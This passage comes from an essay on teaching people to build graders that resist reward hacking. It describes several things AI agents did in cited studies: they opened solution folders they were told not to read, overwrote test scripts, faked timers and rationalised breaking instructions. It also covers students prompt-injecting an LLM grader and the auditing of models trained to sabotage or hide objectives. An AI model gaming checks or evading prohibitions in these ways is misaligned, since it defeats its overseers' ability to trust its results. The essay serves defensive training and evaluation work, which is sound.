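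Students could also raise their scores without any special wording. The grader was partly random, so they could submit the same essay repeatedly and keep the best result, which one student compared to "spinning a slot machine". An essay with a 5% chance of getting full marks on each run would have a 98% chance of getting them at least once in 80 tries (1 − 0.95⁸⁰). About 150 students mentioned the randomness as a problem. Reinforcement learning can exploit a noisy grader in a similar way.

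The staff had expected some of this. Their instructions for the essay already told the model to ignore any changes to the criteria, but this did not work reliably. After the second homework, they collected the successful attacks and rewrote the instructions for later assignments, but students reported that the grader for the last one was still ridiculously easy to hack.

Detecting the attacks afterwards seemed easier. The staff had GPT-4 review the submissions and original evaluations for the second homework, and it flagged about 44% of students, the same share that admitted to hacking, though the matching percentages do not prove that it flagged the right people. The staff did not change the scores because they had never told students about this check.

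The 47% figure probably would not hold in most courses. These students had chosen a class on generative AI, and 51% of those in electrical engineering and computer science tried to hack the grader, compared with 27% of those in liberal arts. How a course uses its grader probably matters too. Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, describe a bioinformatics course whose 119 students never saw the grading instructions, got only one evaluation after the deadline and could ask for a person to review the result. Students in such a course have less opportunity and less reason to find a hack.

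AI graders without protection are still easy to manipulate. In the 2026 study *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, inserting instructions into the text raised essay scores by an average of 6.43 points out of 27.

### Gaming a rule and foreseeing it in your own

People don't need much training to game a rule. According to *Learning Loopholes*, which covers four studies with 733 participants, children start using loopholes at around five or six and expect to get into less trouble for them than for open disobedience. In one experiment described by BOLD, a website about research on learning, fifty children aged five to nine had to help a child in a story be "a little tricky or sneaky" about a parent's request, and the older children came up with more loopholes.

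It isn't surprising that university students can game a rule or a grader when a teacher invites them to, and their success is not evidence that they would foresee the same thing in a rule they wrote themselves. The teachers wrote the rules and the grader, so they are the better comparison for someone who builds training environments. Conti and Caroland expected cheating but did not check the digits. The Birmingham staff planted loopholes but were surprised by the most popular solution. Chiang and colleagues study AI graders, yet students beat their grader both before and after they revised it. Many of the educators who built chatbots had written instructions against giving away answers but never tested whether users could get around them.

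This doesn't mean that the teachers were careless, since they had to close every gap in the rules and the students had far more people and time to find one. The Birmingham paper had six authors, while 86 students had two weeks to look for gaps.

Gaming someone else's rule may still help people write their own. A Birmingham student who saw the bracelet would probably remember encodings when setting a similar exam. The student would be less likely to think of them when writing a customer service rubric, where a model might meet a requirement to apologise by putting "sorry" in every reply.

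One reader of Schneier's blog suggested having half the class supervise an exam while the other half cheats, then swapping roles a week later. Everyone would get a turn at defending, but they would still be enforcing a teacher's rules. Having these students write the rules for the next year's exam would be more useful. Staff could also ask students who had not taken the exam to write rules for it, have both groups list the loopholes they expected, and see which group missed more of the loopholes the new class found.

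## Choosing a format, building a task and scoring it

In the classroom exercises, a teacher usually wrote the rule and the students found ways around it. People who write graders also have to predict which flaws a model will use, recognise a hack in a transcript and repair the grader afterwards. No single exercise trains all these skills well. Organisers can choose from four formats, all of which can use the same small task: puzzles with planted flaws, build-break-fix contests in which teams write graders, forecasts of what a model will exploit, and audits of a model with a hidden flaw.

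### An invented example

In a fictional example, a company has a table with 1,000 rows for 900 customers, because 100 customers appear twice. Each row begins with a customer number. The company asks an AI agent to remove the duplicates. The proxy score is the share of remaining rows without a duplicate, and the true score is the share of the 900 customers who appear exactly once.

An honest agent might find 90 of the duplicates and miss 10. That leaves 910 rows, of which 20 still have a duplicate, so the proxy score is 890/910, or 0.978. The true score is 890/900, or 0.989. An agent that deletes everything except one row scores higher on the proxy, because a single row can't have a duplicate.

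| What the agent submits | Rows left | Proxy score | True score | Proxy minus true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The original table | 1,000 | 0.800 | 0.889 | −0.089 |
| Honest work, 90 duplicates removed | 910 | 0.978 | 0.989 | −0.011 |
| Honest work, all 100 removed | 900 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| One row | 1 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| No rows for any duplicated customer | 800 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.111 |

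Suppose the grader's author notices the one-row trick and requires at least 800 rows. The agent can then delete both copies of every duplicated customer. Exactly 800 rows remain and the proxy score is still 1.0, but the data is now missing 100 customers.

Raising the minimum to 900 rows wouldn't help much. The agent could add 100 invented customers, or keep all 1,000 rows and give each duplicate a new customer number. It would be better to compare the result with a hidden list of the 900 customers, which the organisers have because they made the messy table by copying 100 rows of a clean one. The grader must also reject any row that doesn't match the list. Otherwise the renumbered table would get full marks, since every real number appears once and the grader wouldn't check the 100 invented ones.

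Even the true score is a little crude. It is 0.889 both for the original table and for the table with 100 customers missing, although most companies would much rather have a customer listed twice than missing. The score is good enough for an exercise about large gaps between the two scores, but organisers should expect somebody to point out this flaw.

### Puzzles and build-break-fix contests

In a puzzle, participants read the task and the grader's code and look for a submission that scores well without doing the job. The one-row table would be an easy puzzle and the 800-row version a slightly harder one. Puzzles take little time and effort to run because a program can mark them and participants can try several in an hour, but they mainly train people to list flaws.

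Participants in a puzzle know that a flaw exists, as CTF players do, and will probably stop looking once they find it. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking participants to find every flaw they can and by including a few graders with no known flaw.

Puzzles can also come in pairs, so that participants repair what they have just broken. St. Amour and Tilevich's *Designing a Platform to Train Secure Programming Skills With Attack-and-Defend Exercises* describes SecureCoder, a prototype website that works this way. In one pair of exercises, a short function copies a file's extension into a space that is too small for long extensions. The attacker has to enter a filename that causes an overflow. The defender edits the function, and the site runs the new version on ordinary filenames and then on ones that used to cause the overflow. Fifteen graduate students and software engineers tried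 the site for up to 15 minutes each. On average they agreed that separate attack and defence tasks helped them understand the bug (4.07 out of 5), but the pilot did not test whether they had become better at attacking or defending.

In a build-break-fix contest, each team writes its own grader for the customer table, attacks the other teams' graders and repairs its own. This trains people to list flaws and to repair them. It is the only one of the four formats in which participants learn what was wrong with something they wrote. It takes the most time, and teams may skip the repairs, as most did in Build It, Break It, Fix It.

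Several short rounds are probably better than one long attack followed by one long repair. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 102 command-line tasks, using AI agents instead of people. When the agents repaired each weakness in a grader before attacking again, a stronger model that could read the repaired graders beat them in 63% of attempts. When the agents collected up to 15 successful attacks on each grader and then made a single repair, the stronger model succeeded in 73% or 83% of attempts, depending on whether the repair also had to pass checks that protected honest solutions.

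One of the tasks shows why the rounds helped. The grader compared numbers with a function from a software library, and the attacker replaced that function with one that did nothing. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, the attacker overwrote that one too, and the fixer then moved the comparison into the tests themselves. Nobody looks for the second attack until the first repair is in place. Similarly, nobody needs to delete both copies of a customer until a minimum row count stops them from keeping only one row.

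### Forecasting what a model will do

Participants can also read a task and its grader, write down how likely a particular model is to take each shortcut, and then run the model to see what it does. This is the most direct way to practise prediction, and it is fairly cheap. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran five models on 89 command-line tasks, making 2,225 runs for about $2,500. At that rate, ten tasks with ten runs each would cost around $110.

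The most obvious flaw in a grader is not always the one a model is most likely to exploit. The first customer-table grader obviously gives full marks to a table with one row, but a current model would probably remove the duplicates instead, since that takes one line of code. The hack should become more likely if the honest work is tedious, for instance if the agent has to judge whether each of 5,000 pairs of similar records refers to the same person. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), most models hacked more as games became harder, such as when they had fewer guesses in the word game Wordle.

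Some results would surprise most participants. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni put each task's solution and tests in a folder that the agent could open, and varied the warning in the instructions. With no warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs, and a general request to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%. With the same request, the rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 47.7% to 59.8%. Gemini still opened the files in 16.3% of runs when the instructions prohibited reading that folder.

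Differences like these are also the format's main weakness, because participants may learn one model's habits and find that the next model behaves differently. Organisers should use at least two models from different developers and ask participants to give a reason for each forecast.

### Auditing a model with a hidden flaw

In an auditing exercise, somebody trains a model to misbehave, and participants try to find out how it misbehaves without being told how it was trained. The best-known example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blinded teams found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to estimate how often others would succeed. The result also doesn't show that the teams learned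 anything they could use on another model, because it only measures how well they audited this one.

A more recent exercise at Anthropic would be easier to copy. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at the company and mixed them with two models that had no such training. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then had two hours to estimate the probability that each model was a saboteur.

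The auditor got all five right. He put the chance of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two. The automated agent alone had flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the two it missed was in individual transcripts, but it disappeared when the agent averaged and summarised thousands of them. The auditor found most of that evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

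This is weak evidence of how beginners would do, because the auditor plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits. The saboteurs also had no training in hiding what they did. But the harmless models and the probability estimates are both worth keeping. Including two harmless models penalised an auditor who suspected everything, and because those models were not flawless, a single strange transcript was not enough to identify a harmful one. Asking for probabilities showed how sure the auditor was, which a yes-or-no answer would not have done.

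Organisers don't have to train a model themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 models that cover 14 hidden behaviours, two of which are close to reward hacking. In one, the model writes code that returns the expected test answers for impossible problems and presents it as a full solution. In the other, the model leaves loopholes in reward functions, through which a system could set its own reward. The main models have 70 billion parameters, and smaller versions have 14 billion.

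The models also vary in difficulty. An AI investigator allowed ten guesses per model identified 51% of the behaviours in the easiest group and 22% in the hardest. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from examples and were also trained not to confess. People may not find the same models hard as the AI did, but these figures are a reasonable starting point.

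An auditing exercise works only once for each group, because participants then know the answer. Participants may also find traces of the training rather than the behaviour. For example, one useful trick in AuditBench was to make a model write the user's side of a conversation, which led it to reproduce the kind of user it had seen in training. That would help less with a model that had picked up a hack during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours trained in deliberately may be easier to find than ones that emerge more gradually.

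A simpler version is enough for most groups. Participants could read ten transcripts of agents cleaning the customer table, including some in which the agent deletes both copies, and estimate how likely each one is to be a hack.

| Format | Main skills | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with planted flaws | Listing flaws | Low once somebody has built the puzzles | Participants look for the planted flaw and stop |
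| Build-break-fix | Listing flaws and repairing graders | Several hours of participants' time, plus honest solutions to test each grader | Teams don't repair anything, or their graders block honest work |
| Forecast, then run | Predicting what a model will exploit | About a dollar a run, plus waiting time | Participants learn one model's habits |
| Auditing a trained model | Recognising hacks | High, unless organisers use existing models or transcripts | Participants find traces of the training, and the exercise can't be repeated |

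If there is time for only one format, build-break-fix is probably the best choice, because it is closest to what grader authors do at work. A forecasting round adds little work, since the teams will have already written the graders. Full audits make the most sense for people whose job is to review models or their transcripts.

### Where tasks can come from

The largest ready-made collection is *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which contains 331 command-line tasks that AI agents have managed to hack. The tasks come from five public benchmarks and nobody planted their flaws, so the flaws show the kinds of mistake that grader authors really make. Bercovich and colleagues looked for hackable tasks by telling agents to cheat, much as Zhong and colleagues did in their audit, and then tested the 395 most promising tasks more thoroughly.

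Organisers should still try each task themselves, because published counts of hackable tasks disagree. Bercovich and colleagues count 331 and Zeng and colleagues count 409, although both report 3,632 successful hacks. For one popular set of 89 tasks, their counts are 14 and 47. The published hacks are also easy to look up, so organisers should change the details of any task they use in a competition.

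Many of the hacks are simple enough to explain to someone who has never used a command line. Zeng and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to make a service wait for a disk. The grader searched the settings file for a certain line, so the agent added the line as a comment, which the computer ignores. In another task, the agent had to write a program that diagnosed failing disks from their data. Its program used the names instead, which included "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd".

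Tasks like the first one are good for practising repairs, because the repair follows from the purpose of the task. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, had to check whether an agent had moved an application to a newer version of its software. Its grader starts the application and checks which version is running, so an agent can't pass just by editing a settings file.

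Terminal Wrench is also a good source of transcripts. As *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) explains, the collection separates hacks from failed attempts and honest solutions, and includes versions of the hacks with the instruction to cheat removed. Participants should see those cleaned-up versions, since the originals reveal the answer. Removing the agent's commentary as well makes the exercise harder. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an AI judge caught 82% of the original hacks, 62% of the cleaned-up ones and 44% of those that showed only the agent's actions. Participants may learn to recognise the rewritten prose, so organisers should rewrite the honest transcripts in the same way.

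Organisers who want to use their own company's tasks can plant the flaws themselves. Roth and colleagues did this with 21 text-based games by adding simulated files that the player could explore. Some of these files contained the solution, and the software recorded a hack whenever the player opened one. Getting the solution had six levels of difficulty, from one where the instructions gave the file's location to one where the file was encrypted in a crowded set of folders and the key was stored elsewhere.

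In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, a script adds the folder and the monitoring to any command-line task written in a common format. The monitoring covers only the planted files, so an agent that cheats in another way counts as honest.

Hidden answers are easy to plant, but people learn more from a flaw in the rules. Five of Roth and colleagues' games have such a flaw. The Sudoku game lets players enter zeros and then ignores them when it checks for a win. The Wordle game accepts a word that is too short and fills in the missing letters correctly. A designer has to invent each flaw for a particular game, and Roth and colleagues warn that a weak model may trigger one by accident. They also assume that the original game has no flaws, which may not be true of a company's real graders.

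EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems that suits build-break-fix exercises. The set has 26 kinds of flaw, each with its own exploitable grader, and one secure grader. Participants can attack a weak grader and compare its score with the secure grader's, as with the hidden customer list. Each problem also contains hints that look like ordinary specifications or error messages, from which a careful reader can work out the flaw. *Countdown-Code*, cited in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), is another environment that separates the proxy reward from the true reward.

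People who don't write code could start with the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, some of which have separate proxy and true scores. In one, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can instead step on a square that makes every tomato look watered. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the games into text for language models. On the tomato game, GPT-5-mini had an average proxy score of 13.3 and a true score of 3.4, while one version of Qwen3 scored 5.0 on both. Participants could play this game on paper.

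The gridworlds also show why it is important to check how a model got a good true score. In a game about letting people switch the agent off, another version of Qwen3 had an excellent true score because it did not avoid the square that shut it down. But its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an item to collect.

### Scoring a break

A break should count when the proxy score exceeds the true score by more than a margin the organisers set in advance. This rule is better than a flag because it also rewards finding flaws that nobody planted.

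The margin is easy to choose for the customer table. An honest agent that removes *k* of the 100 duplicates has a proxy score of (800 + *k*)/(1,000 − *k*) and a true score of (800 + *k*)/900. At least 900 rows always remain, so its proxy score never exceeds its true score. A margin of 0.05 would allow for small accidents, such as a script that loses a few customers, and still catch both hacks. A margin of 0.2 would miss the second hack, whose gap is 0.111. For a less tidy task, organisers can collect several honest solutions and set the margin above their largest gap.

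A gap doesn't prove that anybody meant to cheat. In the data library pandas, one setting of the command that removes duplicates deletes every copy, so an analyst could produce the second hack by mistake. EleutherAI had this problem when it used the gap between its graders to count hacks by models, because weak tests also pass code with unintentional bugs. When a participant breaks a grader, intent matters less, since the grader has the same flaw either way. Organisers should ask for a one-sentence explanation of why the submission works before awarding points.

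Many tasks have no equivalent of the customer list. Programming tasks usually use hidden tests instead, but these may not add much. *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward-hacking benchmark, compared hidden tests, a model acting as judge and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added only a minimal improvement. A person should decide the unclear cases. Participants should also be able to earn points by showing that the organisers' true score is wrong, for example because scoring against the customer list doesn't count invented numbers.

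The easiest way to game this rule is to submit many versions of one idea. For example, there are 1,000 ways to keep a single row of the table. Organisers can reward each cause only once, and treat two breaks as having the same cause if the smallest sensible repair for one also stops the other. Keeping row 7 and keeping row 12 are the same break, because a minimum row count stops both. Deleting both copies of each duplicated customer is a different break, because it still works after that repair. The repair has to be the smallest one because the hidden list stops all of these breaks, so using it as the test would make every break look the same.

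Participants could also flood the grader with guesses. Codeforces, a programming contest site, discourages this through its scoring. Competitors earn points for finding an input that makes a rival's accepted program fail, and lose points for an unsuccessful attempt (Hort and Moonen, 2025, *Codehacks*). An exercise for beginners should probably allow a few failed attempts on each grader before deducting points, or cautious participants may not try anything.

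### Scoring a forecast

A forecast should earn points only if the participant logged it before the run. People easily convince themselves afterwards that they saw a result coming, and even careful researchers can lack proof that they did. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes one result as predicted, not preregistered, because the prediction was written down before the experiment but not timestamped. A shared form that records the time of each entry is enough.

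Each forecast should name the model, the number of runs and an event that a program can check, such as "in at least one of ten runs, the final table will have fewer than 800 rows". A vague forecast such as "the model will cheat somehow" is almost impossible to mark wrong. The number of runs matters because a hack that occurs in 10% of runs has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

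A forecast that the model "will open a file in this folder" avoids arguments over words such as "cheat" and "obey", which people can dispute even when the transcript is clear. In one *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to do the task again without them. In another, a model called GLM-5.2 was told not to read a folder's contents. After running two scripts from the folder, it reasoned that the instructions did not forbid running them.

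Probabilities need a scoring rule that rewards people for saying what they believe. One simple option is

points = 0.25 − (*p* − *x*)²,

where *p* is the participant's probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 always earns nothing. A forecast of 0.8 earns 0.21 if the event happens and loses 0.39 if it doesn't.

If a participant believes the probability is *q*, the expected score for reporting *p* is 0.25 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)². Only the last term depends on the report, so the expected score is highest when *p* equals *q*. A participant who believes 0.7 can expect to gain 0.04 points by reporting it, but to lose 0.05 by exaggerating to 1.0.

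Participants could still collect points by forecasting things everybody knows, such as that a model won't delete the whole table in every run. Organisers can prevent this by choosing the questions and having everyone answer all of them. A large prize for first place would also be a mistake, because a participant who is behind can improve their chance of winning by making extreme forecasts.

Each run should start with no memory of earlier runs. Roth and colleagues let some models play ten games in a row with a memory of earlier ones, and found that a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. Ten games in one session are therefore much less informative than ten separate runs.

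### Scoring a repair

A repair should count only if every known hack now fails and honest work still passes. In the customer table, suppose a score of 0.95 is a pass. Requiring at least 800 rows stops the one-row hack and lets through the honest table with 910 rows, so it is a valid repair until somebody finds another hack. Requiring exactly 900 rows stops both hacks but fails the honest agent that missed ten duplicates.

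Without the second half of the rule, builders would score best by writing a grader that rejects everything. A subtler grader accepts only the organisers' own solution, for example by comparing each submission with it character by character, so it fails an honest agent that sorts the rows differently. Builders should therefore earn points for each honest solution their grader accepts, and they should not see all of those solutions beforehand.

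Zeng and colleagues tested how much such checks matter. Their full system had a reviewer look for repairs that changed the meaning of the task, ran the new grader on known honest solutions, and had an agent solve the task from scratch. With all three checks, honest attempts by Claude Opus 5 passed 91.2% of the time. Without them, only 71.2% passed, while the success rate of attacks by a model that could read the grader dropped only slightly, from 63.1% to 57.5%.

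Known solutions are not quite enough to test a repaired grader. One repair passed all 11 but would have rejected a new honest solution, because it relied on a file the repaired grader no longer collected. In a contest, a participant from another team could solve the task without seeing the grader, and their solution could serve as a final test of the repair.

Organisers can produce more test cases by altering a correct answer. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests its grader this way, with some changes that keep a solution valid and others that make it invalid. For the customer table, shuffling the rows or keeping the second copy instead of the first should not affect the score, but deleting 100 customers or changing their numbers should lower it.

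If a language model does the grading, the test cases should include very strange submissions. During training with an early version of the Gaia2 grader, an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which caused the model judge to accept wrong answers. The developers stopped this by adding a check on answer style.

Builders might also leave an easy flaw in their own grader to earn points for repairing it. To prevent this, a repair should never restore more points than the break took away. Organisers could sensibly return half of the lost points when the repair passes its tests and the other half if it survives the next round of attacks. Two friends could still agree that one will leave a flaw for the other to find, so organisers should assign targets at random and hide the authors' names.

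Some participants will attack the scoring software, especially after a day of learning to look for flaws. SecureCoder runs submissions in an isolated environment with limits on memory, running time and network access, and an exercise on graders needs at least these protections. The hidden customer list should be on a different machine from the submissions. Anyone who still reaches it has found a real flaw in the organisers' grader, and a separate prize for reporting it would give them a reason not to exploit the flaw.

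## AI agents as opponents, and what is left for people to learn

AI agents can find and repair many security faults in graders, so an employer might reasonably ask why staff should spend a day learning to break graders themselves. Agents are less reliable when a repair depends on what the task was for, and people probably still have the most to learn about repairs of that kind.

### How agents harden a grader

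After their audit of command-line tasks, Zhong and colleagues built a system that repairs graders. They call it a hacker-fixer loop, and each round has three steps:

1. *Attack.* One agent, the hacker, tries to get full marks without doing the task. It has up to three attempts and can read about the ones that failed.
2. *Repair.* A second agent, the fixer, studies the successful attack and edits a copy of the grader to block it. If the fixer decides that the hacker did the work honestly after all, it leaves the grader alone.
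3. *Check.* A third agent, the solver, does the task honestly. If the new grader passes its work, the repair stays. Otherwise the system discards the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The loop runs for up to ten rounds, or until the hacker fails three times in a row.

The hacker can also read the grader's code, and fixers working on different tasks can share repairs. Sharing works well on KernelBench because all its tasks use the same code to time a submission. An agent that makes the timer always return zero appears infinitely fast on every task, and a single repair can stop this everywhere. On the task that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, every repair in the final grader came from fixers working on other tasks.

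In the results, published in June 2026, a fairly weak model (Gemini 3 Flash) hardened the graders. A stronger model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) then attacked them without seeing their code. Some attacks started from a description of a known exploit, while others had no hint.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| KernelBench: attacks using known exploits that succeeded | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: attacks without hints that succeeded | 76% | 0% |
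| KernelBench: honest solutions accepted | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal-Bench: attacks using known exploits that succeeded | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench: attacks without hints that succeeded | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench: honest solutions accepted | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench figures include an extra repair made after the loop had finished. A single reference solution had stood in for a solver agent, and it was such a poor substitute that the loop's final grader rejected every honest attempt in the test, along with every attack. The researchers then showed the fixer an honest solution that the grader had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it through. This brought the acceptance rate for honest attempts back to 98%, and the grader still rejected every attack.

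So an agent could correct the problem once somebody pointed it out. During the loop, one fixer had noticed the problem unprompted by writing an honest solution of its own to try. It corrected the problem, but the loop soon copied the problem back in from other tasks.

Terminal-Bench was harder because its tasks have less in common. People had found all eight known exploits, most of which replace a program that the grader relies on. The most successful exploit leaves a background process running that waits for the grader's test script to appear and then overwrites it. It worked in 87% of attempts before the hardening and 73% afterwards. Zhong and colleagues write that some exploits found by people need creative leaps that agents currently miss. I wouldn't design a course around that gap, because a stronger hacking agent would probably close much of it.

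Wang and colleagues tried a similar loop on whole benchmarks. Their auditing agent, BenchJack, attacks a benchmark. A coding agent then patches it, and BenchJack audits the patched version. Over three rounds on four benchmarks, the share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%. It reached zero on WebArena and on OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a desktop computer.

These were the four benchmarks on which a single round of patches had already worked fairly well. Wang and colleagues left out the six with faults in their basic design, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, because more patches would still have left the grader within the agent's reach. The figure of under 10% therefore applies to well-designed benchmarks, not typical ones. It counts only hacks, so it doesn't show whether the patches had also caused honest work to be rejected.

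### What agents leave for people

If a company's graders mostly fail because agents can reach files they shouldn't, it should probably run a hardening loop before it arranges staff training. Zhong and colleagues spent about $5,000 on model use for all their hardening runs and tests, or roughly $30 a task. Four jobs still seem likely to remain for people, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

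Of the skills left for people to learn, the best-supported is deciding whether a patch distorts the task. When a solver agent passes once, that shows only that one honest solution still works. On Terminal-Bench, a solver agent checked every repair, yet the graders accepted 11 percentage points fewer honest attempts than before the repairs.

In one task, the agent had to debug a program that fits a statistical model. Hackers had faked the signal that the fitting was complete, so the fixer added tests that compared the program's calculations with a reference version. Those tests also rejected solvers that had added regularisation, a standard way to stop a model from fitting noise. Whether regularisation is acceptable depends on what the person who set the task wanted, which the fixer may have had no way to know.

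People also have to state what a task is meant to achieve so that anyone can judge whether a solution is a hack. One task asked an agent to use network monitoring tools to find suspicious requests from an application. The agent instead opened the application's source code and copied out the addresses. Zhong and colleagues count this as a hack, which is right if the task is meant to test network monitoring, but a client who only wanted the addresses would probably be happy with the result.

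The same question came up when the researchers decided what counted as a successful attack on KernelBench. They set the threshold at a 12-fold speedup instead of 10-fold because a few submissions in between had gained speed by using less precise arithmetic, which was arguably legitimate. People made the decisions in these cases, but that doesn't show an agent would have done worse, and in easy cases it could probably infer the intent from the instructions. I suspect agents will struggle most when the instructions themselves are wrong, because somebody then has to ask the client.

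The evidence is also mixed on choosing what to measure. One Terminal-Bench task required the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. Inside the simulated computer, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no revised test could distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different evaluation set-up. This does not establish that a person must design it, because their fixer was not allowed to change the task's instructions, and an agent with more freedom might have suggested something sensible. But somebody would still have to decide whether to build the new set-up, accept a weaker check or drop the task.

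The case for using people on tasks with no checkable answer is entirely inference. Both loops need a grader that gives a score and some way to tell whether an attack has worked. Neither study tested whether agents can repair a rubric for a letter to a bereaved customer, where the rubric's author may not be able to say what a good letter is until they read a bad one. People are not automatically good at this either, as the videos of the simulated care robot showed.

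These results are evidence about which jobs are left for people, but not about whether an exercise can teach them. They suggest spending less time on known faults in code and more on comparing patches, writing down what a task is for, and arguing about borderline solutions. Participants probably still need some practice at attacking, since it is hard to judge a repair without understanding the attack it is supposed to stop.

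### Using agents in the exercise

Agents can also make the exercise better, partly because they are fast. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the 17 new challenges of a university CTF. The best agent took about four hours in total, an average of 14 minutes per challenge, including the ones it failed. By running several agents in parallel, organisers could probably attack every team's grader during a short break.

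A full hardening loop takes too long for that. Zhong and colleagues' main KernelBench run took about 24 hours to go through 14 iterations, some of which only shared repairs. In a two-day exercise, organisers could run a loop overnight and let teams compare its repairs with their own in the morning.

Agents also find hacks that nobody planted. On KernelBench, the known exploits had all stopped working by the eighth iteration, but the hacker agent was still finding new ones when the run ended. Organisers could run a hacker agent on their own tasks beforehand and keep the most instructive results. They should read each one, because a model judge classed 10% of the passing attacks on Terminal-Bench as honest solutions, in which the agent had ignored its instructions and completed the task legitimately.

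Participants can also list the flaws they expect and compare their list with what an agent finds. An agent's failure to find a flaw is poor evidence that the flaw isn't there. When Zhong and colleagues withheld the grader's code and repairs from other tasks, the hacker agent gave up after two rounds, even though 52% of attacks using known exploits still worked. A participant who lists a flaw the agent missed should therefore have a chance to demonstrate it. Forecasts of what a model will do unprompted still need to be scored against runs with ordinary instructions.

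### When participants bring their own agents

Participants may give the whole exercise to an agent. CTF organisers have dealt with this for longer than anyone teaching reward hacking, and competitive players now use agents routinely. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports figures from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions. At its main 2026 event for companies' security teams, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, compared with three in 2025, although the challenges and entrants had also changed.

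*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by the developers of an agent that won a $50,000 prize, was a little premature in describing jeopardy CTFs as a solved game for well-built agents. Pogorelec reports that at the same competition, in November 2025, a human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. But the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster, and models have improved considerably since.

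What people do when they have an assistant matters more for teaching. Tang and colleagues gave 41 participants in their 24-hour CTF a chat assistant and recorded what they typed. Beforehand, 80% had said they would work with it by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Most had also said they wanted to understand commands before running them, yet the median time between the assistant suggesting a command and the participant pasting back the result was 23 seconds. Participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions.

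Some weaker players pasted the same challenge into the assistant repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' requests overall. One complete beginner instead asked the assistant questions, applied the answers to the next problem, and finished second among the players with no experience. Players could therefore still learn while using the assistant, but it made learning very easy to skip. The best autonomous agent would have come second in the competition, at a cost of about $95.

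### How organisers have responded

sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026* (2026) is an organiser's account of a university CTF that banned people from using language models to solve challenges and tried hard to enforce the ban. Of about 800 teams, the organisers disqualified just over 100. Thirty-six of the world's top 50 teams had entered, and only eight of them escaped disqualification.

The organisers looked for very fast solutions to puzzles that should take a good player 20 to 30 minutes, and asked the teams they suspected to explain their work. Honest teams explained it enthusiastically and often had opinions about the puzzle, while others sent polished documents clearly written by an AI. The clearest sign was a made-up flag, which a team might submit when its agent couldn't solve the puzzle and guessed a plausible one, and nobody had read the agent's reasoning. Only one of about twenty appeals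 succeeded, but the organiser doubts that these methods will keep working and doesn't recommend the policy for most events.

*We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (camel4.dev, 2026) describes another university event that banned AI. The 65 bans were for all kinds of cheating, including second accounts, and AI use was often hard to prove.

LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy*, by contrast, trusts players to obey the rules. It bans all generative AI, including automatic code completion, on the grounds that a simple rule is easier to understand than a partial limit. EPFL (2026), the Swiss university that hosts the event, reports that players at the in-person final liked the ban. That is the host's own publicity, but people who choose to attend a competition without AI may well enjoy it.

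Some events run two contests instead. UMassCTF (2026) set the same challenges in two divisions but allowed autonomous agents in only one. In the other, players could ask a chatbot questions or get help with a script, but could not hand it a challenge and wait for the flag. That division relied on honesty and offered no prizes, to avoid giving anyone a reason to cheat. *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (dax, 2026) describes a Canadian competition with separate scoreboards, where twice as many players signed up for the one without AI. Its organisers still had to act as "AI police", and some players were unsure what counted as giving part of a challenge to an AI tool.

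Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, argues against relying on bans. In his view, a jeopardy scoreboard increasingly measures how much model use a team can afford, so organisers should score teams against one another on problems with no single answer. In one of his challenges, teams worked out how a shooting game communicated with its server and built bots that played against other teams' bots. A build-break-fix contest already scores teams partly against one another, because a grader's score depends on how well other teams attack it. But a team could still have an agent do both the building and the breaking.

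### Ban, allow or predict first

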